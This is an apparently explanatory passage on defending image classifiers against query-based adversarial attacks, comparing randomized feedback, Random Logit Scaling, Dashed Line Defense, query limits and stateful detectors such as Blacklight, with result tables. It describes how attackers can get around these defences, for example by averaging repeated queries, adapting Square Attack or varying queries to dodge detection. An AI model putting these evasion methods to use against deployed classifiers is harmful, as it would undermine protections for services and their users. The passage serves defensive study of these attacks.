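But slower learning doesn't necessarily reduce the damage much. The earlier attacker tried three corruptions 100 times each before settling on one for the remaining 700 rounds. The reversals raise its chance of settling on the second best from 8% to about 24%, but lower its expected number of successes only from about 545 to 533. In the long run its regret is still sublinear, because a fixed $q$ below 1/2 only multiplies the number of tries it needs.

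This small benefit comes with harm to honest users who rely on the same reports, because a quarter of them get a false one. A filter that is right 90% of the time would give them a correct answer only 70% of the time.

If the attacker has another way to tell whether an attack succeeded, the defence fails completely and the reversed reports mislead only honest users. For example, a spammer can check whether a message reached an inbox it controls, and a jammer can listen for acknowledgements.

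*ADS-C* (2026), a defence against copying a classifier through its answers, notes that an attacker can also undo fresh randomness by repeating a query and combining the answers. If each answer is independently wrong with probability $q = 0.25$, the majority of 11 answers is wrong only about 3% of the time. *ADS-C* avoids this by altering its answer to a given input the same way every time, but users with the affected inputs then always get the wrong answer. Fixed alterations also don't stop an attacker that averages over many different inputs, as it would when comparing general methods of attack.

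### Scores that mislead the attacker

An image classifier can mislead an attacker without giving honest users a wrong label. Many attacks search for changes to the image that reduce the margin, the difference between the scores of the correct label and the highest-scoring other label. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the model's scores by a random number before turning them into probabilities. If a change reduces the margin from 2 to 1.9, but the random factor is 0.5 before the change and 1.5 after it, the attacker sees the margin rise from 1 to 2.85.

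The paper also tests an attacker that averages repeated answers. The defence resists this attacker better than earlier defences based on random noise, though averaging still helps the attacker. The defence has no effect on attacks that use only the label.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) alters the reported margin by a fixed rule, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information. An earlier defence, AAA-linear, made the margin appear to rise when it was falling, so an attacker could beat it by looking for a rising margin instead. Dashed Line Defense divides the margin into narrow bands. The reported margin rises with the true one in every other band and falls as the true one rises in the rest. With the settings used in the experiments, a true margin of 3 appears as 3.9 or 0.9, depending on its band.

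Fu and colleagues tested the defences with four versions of Square Attack: the original, one that reverses direction when it gets stuck, and two that sometimes accept an apparently worse image. The attacker had up to 2,500 queries per image. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that the classifier still labelled correctly, first under the original attack and then under whichever version worked best:

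| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 → 1.6 | 3.1 → 3.1 | 15.1 → 15.1 |
| Random noise added to the image | 53.3 → 53.1 | 53.8 → 53.8 | 73.0 → 73.0 |
| AAA-linear | 73.4 → 22.2 | 79.9 → 17.5 | 91.9 → 40.6 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3 → 60.9 | 76.4 → 66.3 | 91.0 → 81.4 |

Of the three defences, AAA-linear looked best against the original attack but was the weakest once the attacker adapted. Adding noise to the image was harder to get around, but it made the classifier mislabel 2.5% to 4.3% of the images it would otherwise have labelled correctly. Dashed Line Defense changed none of the classifier's labels and did best against adaptive attackers.

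These results may still overstate the protection. Within each interval, the two rules give values in separate ranges, so an attacker that knew the defence's settings could tell which rule produced a reported margin, contrary to what Fu and colleagues argue, and work out the true margin. None of the four versions tried this. The defence also does nothing against attackers that use only labels.

### Query limits and detection

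A query limit works best when each query reveals little. In the example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the attacker needed about 270 tries with honest reports and 1,080 with reversed ones. A limit of 500 queries per account would stop the attacker only in the second case, and the attacker could get around it with three accounts. A limit also does little against an attack that needs only 15 queries, like the one by Cheng and colleagues that used a similar network as a stand-in. Changing the victim often can also slow learning, as it did for the jammer, because old results stop being useful.

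Detectors look for the similar queries an attacker sends as it adjusts an image. One detector, Blacklight, compares parts of each new image with those of all earlier ones, so spreading the queries over several accounts doesn't hide them. But it also flags harmless series of similar images, such as stills from a security camera.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second test. Once at least 15 similar queries have arrived, their detector checks whether the model's confidence in the original label follows a pattern over time. An attacker bases each query on earlier answers, so its confidence scores tend to be correlated, while those for camera stills should vary more independently. The table gives averages over five attacks:

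| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

A false-alarm rate of 6% would still be a problem for a large service. If it applied to all honest queries, a service that receives a million of them a day would flag 60,000. Ordinary traffic may cause fewer false alarms than this test, in which camera stills made up two sevenths of the honest images.

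Lee and colleagues also tested an attacker that first probes the detector to learn how much it must vary its queries to avoid a match. Their detector makes that amount harder to learn by comparing randomly chosen parts of each image and adding secret randomness to the comparison. They report that the attacker had to vary its images so much that the attack no longer worked. They showed that varying queries in a simpler way gets past Blacklight with little probing.

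The detector needed an average of about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That is soon enough to stop attacks that take hundreds of queries, but too late to stop the fastest ones. The Bayesian optimisation attack by Shukla and colleagues had a median of six queries per success on ImageNet, so at least half of its successes would have come before the detector had the 15 similar queries it requires. An attacker that tests each corruption on a different input may send no similar queries and can still learn which corruption works best.
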